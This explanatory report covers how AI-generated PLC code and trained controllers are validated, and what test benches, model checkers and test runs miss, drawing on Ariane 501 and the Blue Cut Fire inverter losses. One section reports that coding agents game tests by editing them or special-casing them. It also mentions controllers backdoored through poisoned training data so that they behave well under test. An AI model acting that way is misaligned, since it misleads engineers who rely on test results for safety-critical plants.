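# Validating AI-generated control logic for critical infrastructure against untested physical conditions

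## What is AI-generated control logic, and how is it normally tested?

Control logic is the software that reads sensors and commands actuators, such as the valves of a chemical plant, the breakers and inverters of a power grid, or the brakes of a car. Engineers have mostly written it by hand, but in the last few years they have also begun using language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write some of it. For some tasks, they train a neural network to replace the program. "AI-generated control logic" covers both. Someone has to decide whether the result is fit to run real equipment, and much of the evidence for that decision comes from tests on a simulation of the equipment.

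### Loops, scans and trips

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measurement and correction. Take a water tank whose level should stay at 60%. A sensor measures the level. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target, called the setpoint, and works out from the difference how far to open the inlet valve. The level then changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. A very common rule for the calculation is proportional-integral control:

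$$u_k = K_p\, e_k + K_i\, \Delta t \sum_{j \le k} e_j$$

Here $e_k$ is the error at the $k$-th measurement, $\Delta t$ is the time between measurements and $u_k$ is the command to the valve. The gains $K_p$ and $K_i$ are numbers that an engineer tunes until the level settles quickly without swinging back and forth. Engineers call the equipment and process being controlled the plant, whether it is a tank, a generator, a section of grid or a vehicle. Gains that suit a plant may work less well after its valve has worn.

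In factories and utilities, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that works in a fixed cycle called a scan. It copies all its inputs into memory, runs its program from top to bottom, sets all its outputs and starts again, typically every few milliseconds to few tens of milliseconds. This makes PLC programs behave differently from most software. To wait three seconds, a program calls a timer on every scan and checks whether the time has run out, because pausing would stop it from reading its inputs. Stored variables keep their values from one scan to the next. If two lines assign a value to the same output, the later one takes effect, and an input pulse shorter than a scan can be missed. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that uses a language model to write and test PLC code, stresses for this reason that a program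 that compiles may still misbehave over repeated scans.

Regulating a process is a separate job from shutting it down. In the tank, the loop holds the level near 60%. A second system, called the safety function, has its own level switch and shut-off valve, and it stops the inflow if the level reaches 90%, whatever the loop is doing. Engineers say that it "trips" the plant. A power grid has a similar division between the controls that adjust a generator's output and the protection relays that disconnect a faulty line. The two systems are kept independent so that if the regulating program fails, a working safety function can limit the loss to a day of production. If the safety function itself fails, there may be no other system to stop the process, so a claim that "AI runs the plant" means little without knowing which of the two jobs the AI-generated logic does.

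### Code that people can read, and networks that they cannot

A language model that writes control logic produces ordinary source code, usually in Structured Text, the textual language for programmable logic controllers (PLCs) defined by the international standard IEC 61131-3. The PLC can then run this code as it would run an engineer's, without the language model. Engineers can read every line and change individual values, such as a waiting time. Much of the difficulty is in fitting the code into the existing project. It has to reuse the project's declared variables, call its library blocks with the right arguments, and give every output a value. Tu and colleagues consider an output that the code never sets a typical integration defect.

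A neural network has no such text. It takes sensor readings as a list of numbers $x$ and turns them into a command $u$ by arithmetic. With one hidden layer the whole controller is

$$u = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the entries of $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the weights. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. A training procedure runs the network many times, often against a simulated plant, and adjusts them to improve a score, or it adjusts them until the network imitates recorded decisions. A small controller of this form with ten inputs, 64 hidden units and one output has 769 weights. An engineer can print all of them and still find no line that corresponds to "wait until the valve has closed".

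A reviewer can inspect readable code as well as test it, but evidence about a neural network has to come from running it or from mathematical analysis of its weights. If the network was trained in simulation, its first test may also take place in the simulator that produced its behaviour.

### From the model to the site

A test bench is any set-up short of the real plant on which engineers run control logic. Some benches only feed in prepared sensor values and record the outputs. In a closed-loop test, the controller's outputs change the state of the plant, simulated or real, and that state produces the next sensor readings, so an early mistake can grow. A typical project moves through a series of benches, each replacing a simulated part of the set-up with a real one.

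| Stage | Control logic | Controller hardware | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A design model, such as a block diagram | None; a desktop computer | Simulated |
| Software in the loop | The program, compiled for a desktop computer | None; a desktop computer | Simulated |
| Processor in the loop | The program, compiled for its final processor | The real type of processor, often on a development board | Simulated, usually slower than real time |
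| Hardware in the loop | The program as installed | The real controller with its electrical inputs and outputs | Simulated in real time |
| Factory acceptance test | The program as installed | The real controller in its cabinet | Mostly simulated, by switches, signal sources or a simulator |
| Site acceptance test | The program as installed | The real controller in its final place | Real |

Few projects use every row. Code from a language model often has no design model, so its testing starts at the second row. Car and aircraft makers use processor-in-the-loop tests more than PLC users do, because a PLC program normally runs directly on the PLC or the vendor's emulator of it.

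Dai, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Simulation and Test Platform for Control Systems of Unmanned Vehicles*, compare software and hardware testing for drones, cars and boats. In software-in-the-loop testing, the control algorithm and the vehicle model share one computer and can run much faster than the real world, so a developer can try many cases overnight. The results are less credible, however, because the algorithm will later run on different hardware under a different operating system. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real controller, but the simulated vehicle has to keep up with it. To imitate a sensor chip on a fast serial connection, for example, the simulator has to update about every ten nanoseconds, while an ordinary processor takes microseconds. Dai and colleagues therefore simulate such parts on field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits the user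 can configure.

Dai and colleagues observe that many hardware-in-the-loop systems require developers to disable the real controller's hardware drivers and add interface code to exchange data with the simulator. The tested program therefore differs slightly from the one in the vehicle, and the disabled drivers go untested. They also distinguish the credibility of the platform from the credibility of the model. Using real electronics improves the platform but doesn't correct errors in the plant model, such as a wrong friction value.

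The customer normally takes part in the tests in the last two rows of the table. At the factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates the finished cabinet before shipping it, using simulated signals in place of most field devices. The site acceptance test comes after installation and uses the actual sensors, wiring and actuators. It is the first test in the sequence in which every part is real, but it is short and covers only the weather and equipment wear present that week.

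Dai and colleagues list cost, danger and regulatory limits as reasons not to test on the real plant from the start. Many faults are too rare to wait for, and a simulator can inject them on demand. They add that testers can hardly know the true state of a real vehicle, only the sensor readings, and cannot keep wind, temperature and road surface constant between runs. Constant conditions let testers compare two versions of a program, which is a strong reason to use a test bench. But a condition can then stay at one value through an entire test campaign without anyone having chosen that value carefully.

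### Where such logic is in use

The most specific industrial account concerns KUKA, the German robot maker. Tu and colleagues, who work mainly at KUKA and its owner Midea, built their tool for PLC development into KUKA's engineering software, iiQWorks. They say programming and debugging a typical custom project takes about one person-month, and that reports from several internal projects show PLC development time fell by an average of 45%. They do not say how many projects there were, how the time was measured or what it was compared with. Their abstract describes the result as a 45% gain in development efficiency, but a 45% cut in time means about 82% more output per hour.

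They also quote an engineer who finished a customer's PLC code in one day, just before a holiday, with on-site commissioning planned for afterwards. The engineer's account is about writing speed and was given before the code had run at the plant. Tu and colleagues leave acceptance to plant-specific tests and engineer-led commissioning. The KUKA case is therefore decent evidence that a large manufacturer uses the technology in its own projects, weak evidence for the size of the saving, and no evidence of how the code performs in service. KUKA offers customers a separate assistant, iiQWorks.Copilot, which is in a field-test phase with a free basic licence.

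Other suppliers sell similar tools. Siemens states that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use its Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes control software and configures the project around it. Siemens also claims that work is two to five times faster than by hand and that "overall solution quality" improves by 80%, but it does not define that measure. *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026), from the German automation firm Beckhoff, describes a PLC programming assistant that lets engineers choose their own language model. Automation World's *Software Defined Automation Inc. Adds AI Capabilities* describes a tool that turns plain-language descriptions into IEC 61131-3 code following Siemens conventions. These announcements show that the tools are on the market, but Siemens's count of user companies does not show how much of the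 generated code ends up running machines.

The closest available figure for the use of AI-generated control logic comes from a survey by RunSafe Security, a company that sells protection for embedded software (the software inside devices). In December 2025 it reported that 83.5% of respondents had put AI-generated code into production systems. It surveyed a little over 200 embedded-systems professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany (Landon, 2025, *AI Is Accelerating Embedded Software Development, and Organizations Must Evolve Security Practices*). The figure includes people who had done so only "in limited cases" (Help Net Security, *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*).

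The RunSafe survey makes it likely that AI-written code is common in embedded products, but it doesn't show how much of that code commands an actuator. The 83.5% figure for shipping AI-generated code is a share of respondents, not of control systems, and one script in one product counts as much as a whole code base. Embedded code also includes communications, displays and diagnostics, and the survey covered medical devices as well as industrial equipment. In Help Net Security's ranking of AI uses, code generation is at 19%, behind testing and validation at 28%. In the survey, 80.5% said they currently use AI tools in embedded development, fewer than had shipped AI-generated code, perhaps because some received the code from suppliers or had stopped using the tools. RunSafe also has a commercial interest in the finding that such code is widespread and needs protection.

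US nuclear power is a useful check on AI adoption figures because the split between AI for documents and AI for controls is unusually clear there. In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a summary on a Chinese technology news site. The plants mostly adopted tools that help with paperwork. The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, from the Californian company Atomic Canyon, became available to the whole fleet in August, and Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) says it is meant to help plant operators navigate large numbers of documents. One of its two assistants answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and industry technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear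 fleet*. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term.

Not everyone in the field shares that expectation. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, is working with the chip maker Nvidia towards demonstrating an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. In February 2026 this was a research plan, far from standard practice at commercial plants. Engineers in other industries have tried trained controllers on working plants.

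### A valve in the cold

An invented example shows how a program can pass every test on a bench and still be wrong. A hydraulic valve and a pump sit on the same line, and the pump must not run while the valve is open. The program commands the valve to close, waits 3.0 seconds and starts the pump. In Structured Text the core of it takes three lines:

```
CloseValve := StartRequest;
CloseTimer(IN := CloseValve, PT := T#3s);
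RunPump := CloseTimer.Q;
```

The second line calls a timer, whose output `Q` becomes true once `CloseValve` has been true for three seconds. The third line starts the pump at that moment.

Oil thickens as it cools, so the valve moves more slowly in the cold. With oil at 20 °C it closes in 2.0 seconds, and each degree below that adds 0.05 seconds. For a temperature $T$ of 20 °C or less, the closing time in seconds is

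$$t_{\text{close}} = 2.0 + 0.05\,(20 - T)$$

At 10 °C the valve takes 2.5 seconds to close and the program still works. At 0 °C it takes exactly 3.0 seconds, which leaves no margin. At −10 °C it takes 3.5 seconds, so the pump runs for half a second while the valve is still closing. The bench always runs at 20 °C, where the valve closes with a full second to spare, so repeating the test there doesn't show what happens when the oil is cold.

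This program has an implicit dependence on temperature, meaning it relies on an assumption about the plant that no branch in the code tests. Three seconds is long enough only while the oil is at 0 °C or warmer, but the code mentions neither oil nor temperature, so a reviewer who searched for either would find nothing to question.

Suppose instead that the plant has an oil thermometer and that the author adds a branch, with the timer now taking its duration from `WaitTime`:

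```
IF OilTemp < 0.0 THEN
    WaitTime := T#5s;
ELSE
    WaitTime := T#3s;
END_IF;
```

The dependence is now explicit because a branch tests the condition and changes the program's behaviour accordingly. Five seconds is enough down to −40 °C. An explicit dependence can still be a bad one, since a branch that skipped the wait in freezing weather would be just as explicit and far more dangerous than the original. All three versions behave identically at 20 °C, so bench tests at that temperature cannot distinguish them by their outputs. A reviewer can still find the difference by reading the line that handles cold oil, even though no test has ever executed it.

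A trained network doing the same job would have no such line. It might take the oil temperature as an input and respond to it strongly, weakly or not at all, and an engineer who had run it only at 20 °C would not know how strongly it responds.

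## What does a test bench leave out, and how does control logic come to depend on it?

The valve program failed in the cold because the oil temperature never changed on the bench. Temperature is one of many operating conditions that benches omit or hold at one value, usually because varying them is too expensive or takes too much computing time. Control logic can come to rely on the fixed value by accident, through repeated revision against the bench, or because someone intends it to.

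### What benches omit or hold fixed

A simulated actuator often does exactly what the controller commands. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a paper on walking robots, describes simulators that treat motors as perfect sources of torque. A real motor takes time to respond, and a simple model of that lag is

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = u - y$$

where $u$ is the commanded torque, $y$ is the torque delivered and $\tau$ is a time constant. After a sudden change in the command, the motor has made 63% of the change by time $\tau$ and 95% by $3\tau$. A controller tuned on the perfect motor may push harder during that interval and then overshoot. *Physical AI* (2026) adds torque limits and backlash, the free play in gears that reverse direction, to the list of differences. Engineers can measure these on one actuator and put them in the model, but the values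 change as the actuator wears. To reproduce wear they would have to run equipment for years or make worn parts artificially, and parts wear in more than one way.

Testing at different temperatures is easy for a small device but expensive for a plant. A controller fits in a climate chamber, but a long hydraulic line with its pump and valves usually doesn't. On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, where the plant is simulated, the chamber cools only the controller. The simulation includes the effect of oil temperature on the valve only if the modeller knew what that effect was and modelled it.

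Friction and contact are hard to calculate even at constant temperature, because touching surfaces can stick, slip or separate, and the forces change abruptly between these states. To save computing time, most simulation engines use rigid bodies with simplified shapes and often leave out the stiffness of materials, according to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands. Simulating soft ground also takes a lot of computing, so developers often train walking robots only on hard, flat surfaces. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* reports that the resulting controllers fail on carpet or grass. Most simulators also ignore how moisture and wear change friction. This evidence comes from robots, but a sticking valve stem or a wet brake disc involves similar physics.

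*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, finds that simulators either ignore random disturbances or add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and so miss the way real disturbances correlate over time and space. That matters for sensors because controllers often average their readings. Averaging 100 readings makes the typical error ten times smaller if the errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the readings share. Drift, a slow shift in a sensor's zero point, can take months to appear, so an hour on the bench won't show it unless a tester adds it deliberately. Simulated noise also never matches real noise point by point, so *Simulation Credibility Assessment Methodology with FPGA-based Hardware-in-the-loop Platform* (Dai, Ke and colleagues, 2019) suggests comparing statistics such as the mean and variance instead, although two signals can agree on both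 and still differ in how long each error lasts.

A constant communication delay is simple to simulate. Jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next, is harder because it depends on other network traffic, processor load and faults. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging what a bounded test can support, gives the hypothetical example of a robot that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact in reality, partly because the simulation's clock had no jitter. A simulator can also miss events shorter than its time step, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that many simulation pipelines use coarse steps for efficiency.

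Power quality is how closely the supply keeps to its proper voltage, frequency and wave shape. During a short circuit on the grid, the voltage can sag, shift in time and become distorted within milliseconds. Simulating the full waveform across a large grid takes a lot of computing, so grid planners commonly use models that track only the size and phase of the main wave. Testing real equipment against a distorted wave requires a programmable power amplifier large enough to drive it.

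Most benches test one controller, while a working plant may have dozens acting on the same equipment. *Momentary Cessation* (Guttromson and Behnke, 2020) describes solar plants in which a plant-wide controller limited how fast the units could raise their output after a grid fault. In some cases this delayed recovery by up to two minutes, which testing one unit alone would not reveal. A bench with every controller on it would need hardware and software from several suppliers, who may not want to share it.

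Even a bench that could vary all these conditions couldn't try every combination. Eight conditions with five settings each give $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations, which would take 271 days to test at one minute each on a bench that runs in real time. Engineers therefore test a small selection, which may miss a failure that occurs only when cold oil, a worn valve and a late message coincide.

### When the specification and the bench share an assumption

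Suppose an engineer measures a valve closing in 2.0 seconds in a warm room, adds a one-second margin and writes "wait three seconds" in the specification. A colleague uses the same measurement to build the simulated valve. A language model then writes a program that waits three seconds, and it passes the test. The program meets its specification and the bench works as designed, but the test can't show whether three seconds is too short in the cold, because the specification and the simulated valve are both based on the same warm-room measurement.

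Safety methods for machine learning must deal with the same problem. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explain how to argue that a trained component is safe. The main claim is always that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, and developers write those requirements using a description of that environment. Defining the environment makes the limits of the claim visible. But if the description omits freezing weather, the requirements, the training data and the tests can all omit it and still be consistent with one another.

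If a language model writes both the program and its tests from the same specification, the two still share the same assumption. It helps more to have the program checked by someone with a different source of knowledge, such as a maintenance technician who has seen how the valve behaves in January.

### When repeated revision selects for the bench

Developers rarely accept the first version of a program. They or an automatic tool run it, change it and rerun it until it passes, which can create a dependence that wasn't in the specification or the first draft.

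The valve shows how. Suppose a tool tries to shorten the machine's cycle and keeps any version that passes at 20 °C. The valve closes in 2.0 seconds at that temperature, so the tool can cut the wait from 3.0 seconds to 2.1 and still pass every test. The new program works only while

$$2.0 + 0.05\,(20 - T) \le 2.1$$

which means an oil temperature $T$ of at least 18 °C. The original worked down to 0 °C. Every revision improved the bench score, and together they used up nearly all of the margin for cold oil, which the score didn't include.

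Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, add a further risk because they can try to pass the tests without solving the task. An earlier benchmark cited in *Truthgate* (2026) found that frontier models often pass coding tasks that researchers have altered so that no legitimate solution can pass. The models do this by, for example, editing the tests or writing special cases for them. *SpecBench* (2026) measures a less blatant form of this behavior. It gives agents 30 large programming tasks with a visible set of tests, then runs a hidden set that adds no new requirements. The difference between the two scores shows how far an agent has satisfied the visible tests without meeting the specification. The paper concludes that pass rates are unreliable indicators of code quality.

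Both benchmarks use ordinary software, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in PLC code. An agent connected to a hardware-in-the-loop bench may have no way to edit the tests, though it could still write code that fits them too closely. Hidden tests would catch some of that, but they would miss the 2.1-second wait if they ran on the same bench, because the oil would still be at 20 °C.

Training a neural network involves far more revision, often over millions of simulated attempts. If an error in the simulator makes a task easier, a network that relies on the error scores better than one that doesn't, so training favours it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* warns that trained controllers may learn to exploit inaccurate simulated physics and then perform worse on real machines. The scoring rule can also be wrong. *Physical AI* includes among the field's standard problems attempts that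 count as successes in simulation but fail in reality. Both papers, written by people who train robots, describe a known mechanism but don't report how often it occurs in industrial controllers.

### When someone intends it

A developer can also make a program behave well under test and differently elsewhere. Volkswagen's diesel software, which recognised emissions tests, is the best-known example. In readable code, the switch between the two behaviours may be a single branch. In a neural network, an attacker can tamper with the training data so that a particular object or signal triggers a harmful action. Singh and colleagues cite research on robot controllers that performed well on normal tasks despite containing a hidden trigger of this kind. Ordinary test results can therefore look the same whether or not a controller contains such a trigger.

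Gaps in a test bench are more dangerous when someone exploits them deliberately. Logic that depends on a condition by accident might depend on any condition, including one the testers happen to vary. Someone who knows the bench can make the logic depend on a condition the bench never produces, or on a combination so unusual that random testing is unlikely to find it.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

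Both rockets measured their orientation and motion with an inertial reference system. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby, with software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the routine to keep running, but the engineers left it that way to avoid changing software that worked.

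The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, the value became too large to convert, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, because it was running the same program and measuring the same motion. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket broke up.

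The engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause one and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and believed that these had physical limits or a wide safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4's trajectory, and the program implicitly depended on it without checking that it was still true.

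No test exposed the real inertial unit to the Ariane 5 trajectory. Engineers had rigorously tested the unit by itself for environmental conditions, but without the new trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. They had also run many closed-loop simulations of complete Ariane 5 flights, which included the trajectory but used software models in place of the two inertial units.

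The project originally planned to include the real units in the flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. The engineers argued that the units had already passed their own tests, that the bench couldn't generate precise enough signals for them, and that only a model could imitate certain faults. The real unit also ran in one-millisecond steps, while the simulator ran in six-millisecond steps. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision was a mistake, because a system test should check the whole system in its particular use. Qualification missed the fault because the system tests relied on the earlier tests of the unit, and those tests relied on a specification that left out the Ariane 5 trajectory.

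The supplier could have tested the unit by putting it on a turntable and feeding in simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight, and the board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. In its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to run real trajectories on the unit's electronics and to use real equipment in system tests wherever possible. The board also told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, advice that applies equally to a three-second wait.

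### The Blue Cut Fire disturbance

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California reached a group of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. The grid's protection cleared all of them normally. But during one, at 11:45, the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar power, although the fault hadn't cut off any solar plant. The plants' inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current for the grid, had stopped supplying power in response to the fault.

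The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The frequency is normally 60 Hz and fell no lower than 59.867 Hz during the event, but the inverters calculated a value below 57 Hz, at which they were set to trip within 10 milliseconds. They then stayed off for about five minutes.

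An inverter estimates frequency by tracking how fast the voltage wave moves through its cycle. A fault can shift the wave suddenly, which engineers call a phase jump. If the wave falls back by $\Delta\varphi$ degrees during a measurement lasting $\Delta t$ seconds, a simple estimate of the frequency is

$$f_{\text{est}} = 60 - \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360\,\Delta t}$$

If the wave jumps by 20 degrees, a measurement over one cycle of 1/60 second gives 56.7 Hz, although the grid is still running at 60. Real inverters filter their measurements in various ways, so this is only an illustration of how a very brief measurement can turn a shift in the wave into a false frequency. The program explicitly tested for 57 Hz, but it also relied on an unstated assumption that the measurement remained accurate during a fault.

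About 450 MW more was lost when inverters briefly stopped feeding in current because the voltage had fallen below 90% of normal. They took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on overcurrent protection, for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating when NERC published its report.

In the case of the 700 MW, the tests had left out the distorted waveform of a nearby transmission fault. The manufacturers later played recordings of the event into their inverters, and one model again calculated a frequency close to its 57 Hz limit. As with Ariane, a test bench could reproduce the failure once someone supplied the right input.

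The inverters had passed the certification that the US electrical code required of solar developers, under a product standard called UL 1741. Its tests drew on IEEE 1547, a 2003 standard intended for generators of less than 10 MW on local distribution lines. One of its main concerns was that a small generator might keep a disconnected section of line live, so it favoured inverters that switched off readily. But large plants on transmission lines need to stay connected through a short disturbance. NERC's own standard added to the confusion because its table listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. Manufacturers thought this meant inverters had to trip, and NERC recommended considering a revision to make clear that they were only permitted to.

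As an immediate fix, the manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, far longer than the fault, which had lasted about 42 milliseconds. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547 then required inverters to stay connected through phase jumps, and a 2020 companion standard specified the test. Darbali-Zamora, Johnson and colleagues tried that test on two older inverters in *Evaluation of Photovoltaic Inverters Under Balanced and Unbalanced Voltage Phase Angle Jump*. One passed, although nobody had programmed it for the new requirement. The other disconnected 0.16 seconds after a 60-degree jump on one of its three phases and reported an overvoltage, possibly because the jump had disrupted its voltage calculation. Two inverters are too few to show how common the weakness is, but the second result suggests that phase jumps can affect voltage measurements as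 well as frequency measurements.

Grid simulations had missed the problem too. According to Guttromson and Behnke, planning models indicated that faults like these should cause no loss of large solar plants. Even in studies after the fire, NERC could not model the frequency error and assumed that the new settings would fix it. For various reasons, faults continued to cause solar losses, including nearly 900 MW during another California fire in October 2017 and further losses in two large disturbances near Odessa, Texas, and in the 10 April 2023 event described in NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*.

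### Could AI-generated control code already have caused a failure?

Engineers wrote the logic in both cases by conventional means. To blame a failure on AI-generated code, an investigator has to find out how the program was written as well as what it did. The Ariane board had the source code, flight data and memory from the recovered units. NERC traced the frequency error to one inverter model, but its public account doesn't name the manufacturer or discuss who wrote the software. If an engineer edits a language model's draft and installs the result, there may be no record of which lines came from the model. Trained systems have had public trouble with unusual conditions, as when Waymo's driverless cars stalled during a San Francisco blackout, but that wasn't a fault in generated PLC code.

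For these reasons, a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that the code is safe. Some failures also go unnoticed. The system that recorded the solar losses took a reading about every four seconds, and NERC warned that it could miss shorter losses. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they counted eleven such events between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire.

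A record with no reported failures would still put an upper limit on the failure rate if the amount of use were known. With no failures in $n$ controller-years of independent operation, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$ per controller-year. For 1,000 controller-years, that is one failure every 333 controller-years. If investigators identify and publish only a share $d$ of failures, the limit becomes $3/(nd)$, or one failure every 33 controller-years if one in ten is published. The RunSafe and Siemens adoption figures are not enough to calculate this limit for AI-generated control code, because neither gives the hours that such code has spent running a plant.

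## What do compilers, model checkers and test runs establish about generated code?

Before generated code reaches a test bench, it can go through several cheaper automatic checks. The valve program with the fixed three-second wait, which fails in cold oil, would pass every check described below unless the analysis includes the valve itself.

### Compiling the program

A compiler checks syntax and types. For example, it rejects code with a missing semicolon, or with a timer set to the plain number `3` where it expects a duration such as `T#3s`. The result holds for only one dialect, because PLC makers have each adapted Structured Text. Siemens's version requires a semicolon after `END_IF`, but the version for CODESYS, a PLC programming environment, does not (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *A Multi-Agent Framework for Extensible Structured Text Generation in PLCs*).

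The compiler then builds the program into the project. It checks that `StartRequest` exists and is a Boolean, that `CloseTimer` is a timer, and that the call passes the right arguments. A pass means the project builds and the PLC can probably load it. The compiler has no information about the plant, so it would accept a zero-second wait as well as a three-second one.

### Translating it into a mathematical model

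A model checker searches all the states that a program can reach, but it needs the program in a mathematical form. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool that translates Structured Text into C and places the result in an endless loop, where each pass represents one scan. On each pass, the tool gives every input an arbitrary value, runs the program once and checks the stated properties. The search therefore has to include cases where an operator presses and releases the start button at any moment.

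The translation also has to reproduce the timers. For ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language, the tool represents a timer as a counter that rises by one in each scan while its input is on and returns to zero when the input goes off. At 10 milliseconds per scan, three seconds becomes 300 scans. But some vendors' timers keep their count when the input drops briefly, according to Salari, Enoiu and colleagues in *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*. With such a timer, an intermittent start request could start the pump once the closing commands add up to three seconds, even if the valve had partly reopened between them. A proof that assumes the timer resets would not rule this out.

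A faulty translation can make a proof worthless. An earlier version of Dantas and colleagues' tool ignored the timers in a traffic-light program, so it checked a version in which the outputs that depended on them never changed. Every safety property about those outputs held only for that reason.

Engineers sometimes simplify a program to make a proof possible. Salari and colleagues verified 13 program units from a train's brake system, each in about half a minute. They kept the full logic of six units and simplified the other seven. Their timer model records whether a timer has expired but not how long it runs, so a three-second wait and a three-minute wait are identical in the model. They say that the proofs for the simplified units apply to the simplified versions.

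### Proving a property for every scan

Engineers write the properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A reasonable property for the valve program is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{RunPump} \rightarrow \mathbf{H}_{3\,\mathrm{s}}\,\text{CloseValve}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at the end of every scan" and $\mathbf{H}_{3\,\mathrm{s}}$ means "throughout the last three seconds". The formula means that whenever the pump is running, the program has been commanding the valve to close for at least three seconds.

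Some checkers search only a fixed number of scans. A search of the first 100 scans would find no violation here, but it would end before the pump starts, because the timer needs 300 scans. PLCverif, which the particle-physics laboratory CERN has used in production since 2019, limits its search this way by default. It also offers an unlimited search, which works poorly with large timer values.

Dantas and colleagues use k-induction to prove a property for any number of scans. The checker first proves that the property holds in the first $k$ scans. It then proves that whenever the property holds for $k$ consecutive scans, it also holds in the next one. This is a much stronger result than a test can give, although the paper demonstrates the method on only one Structured Text program.

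The valve program satisfies the property above, and a checker that handled its timer correctly could prove it. But the property refers only to the two commands, not to the valve itself, so the proof would not show that three seconds is long enough. It would be valid whether the oil was at −10 °C or 20 °C.

### Running it with forced inputs

A test run executes the compiled program, so it can also expose errors in the compiler or the translation. The tester forces `StartRequest` on and checks that `RunPump` is still off after 2.9 seconds and on after 3.1. The result covers only the input sequences that the tester tried, and the inputs don't respond to the outputs because no real or simulated valve moves.

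Such a run can still catch mistakes that a compiler accepts. Tu and colleagues describe a controller at a coking refinery that needed a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when a transmitter failed, and the failure took priority if both happened. An early version from their tool compiled, but it produced 2500 when they forced a low flow. The tool corrected the code and repeated the checks. A competing tool's version also compiled, but its second assignment would have overwritten the fault setting when both conditions occurred.

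### Adding the valve

Most formal analysis of PLC programs examines one program in isolation from its physical surroundings, according to Lee and Bae (2025) in *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments*. For the valve, adding the surroundings takes very little. Let $c$ be the closing time in scans of 10 milliseconds, and let $n$ count how long the valve has been closing:

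$$n_{k+1} = \begin{cases} n_k + 1 & \text{if CloseValve is on} \\ 0 & \text{if CloseValve is off} \end{cases} \qquad 200 \le c \le 350$$

The valve is closed once $n \ge c$. The range for $c$ corresponds to closing times from 2.0 to 3.5 seconds, and the checker may choose any value in it, just as it may choose any input. The property can now refer to the valve itself:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{RunPump} \rightarrow n \ge c\big)$$

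This time the checker finds a violation. For example, it sets $c$ to 350 and holds the start request on. The pump starts after 300 scans, half a second before the valve finishes closing. The checker reports this sequence as a counterexample, which shows the engineer the closing time and the inputs that cause the fault. If the engineer changes the wait to five seconds, the checker can prove the property for the whole range.

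But the result depends on the range the engineer enters. An engineer who had measured the valve only down to 10 °C might enter 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, and the checker would then report that the three-second program is safe. It searches the range thoroughly but doesn't test whether the range is right. Trying a slower valve is easier with a checker than on a test bench, because the engineer only has to change one number instead of cooling a hydraulic line.

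With no limit on the closing time, the checker would reject every fixed wait, because the valve might never close. A better program would wait for a switch that confirms the valve is closed. The checker could then prove that the pump never runs without that confirmation, whatever the oil temperature, and the remaining assumption would be that the switch works.

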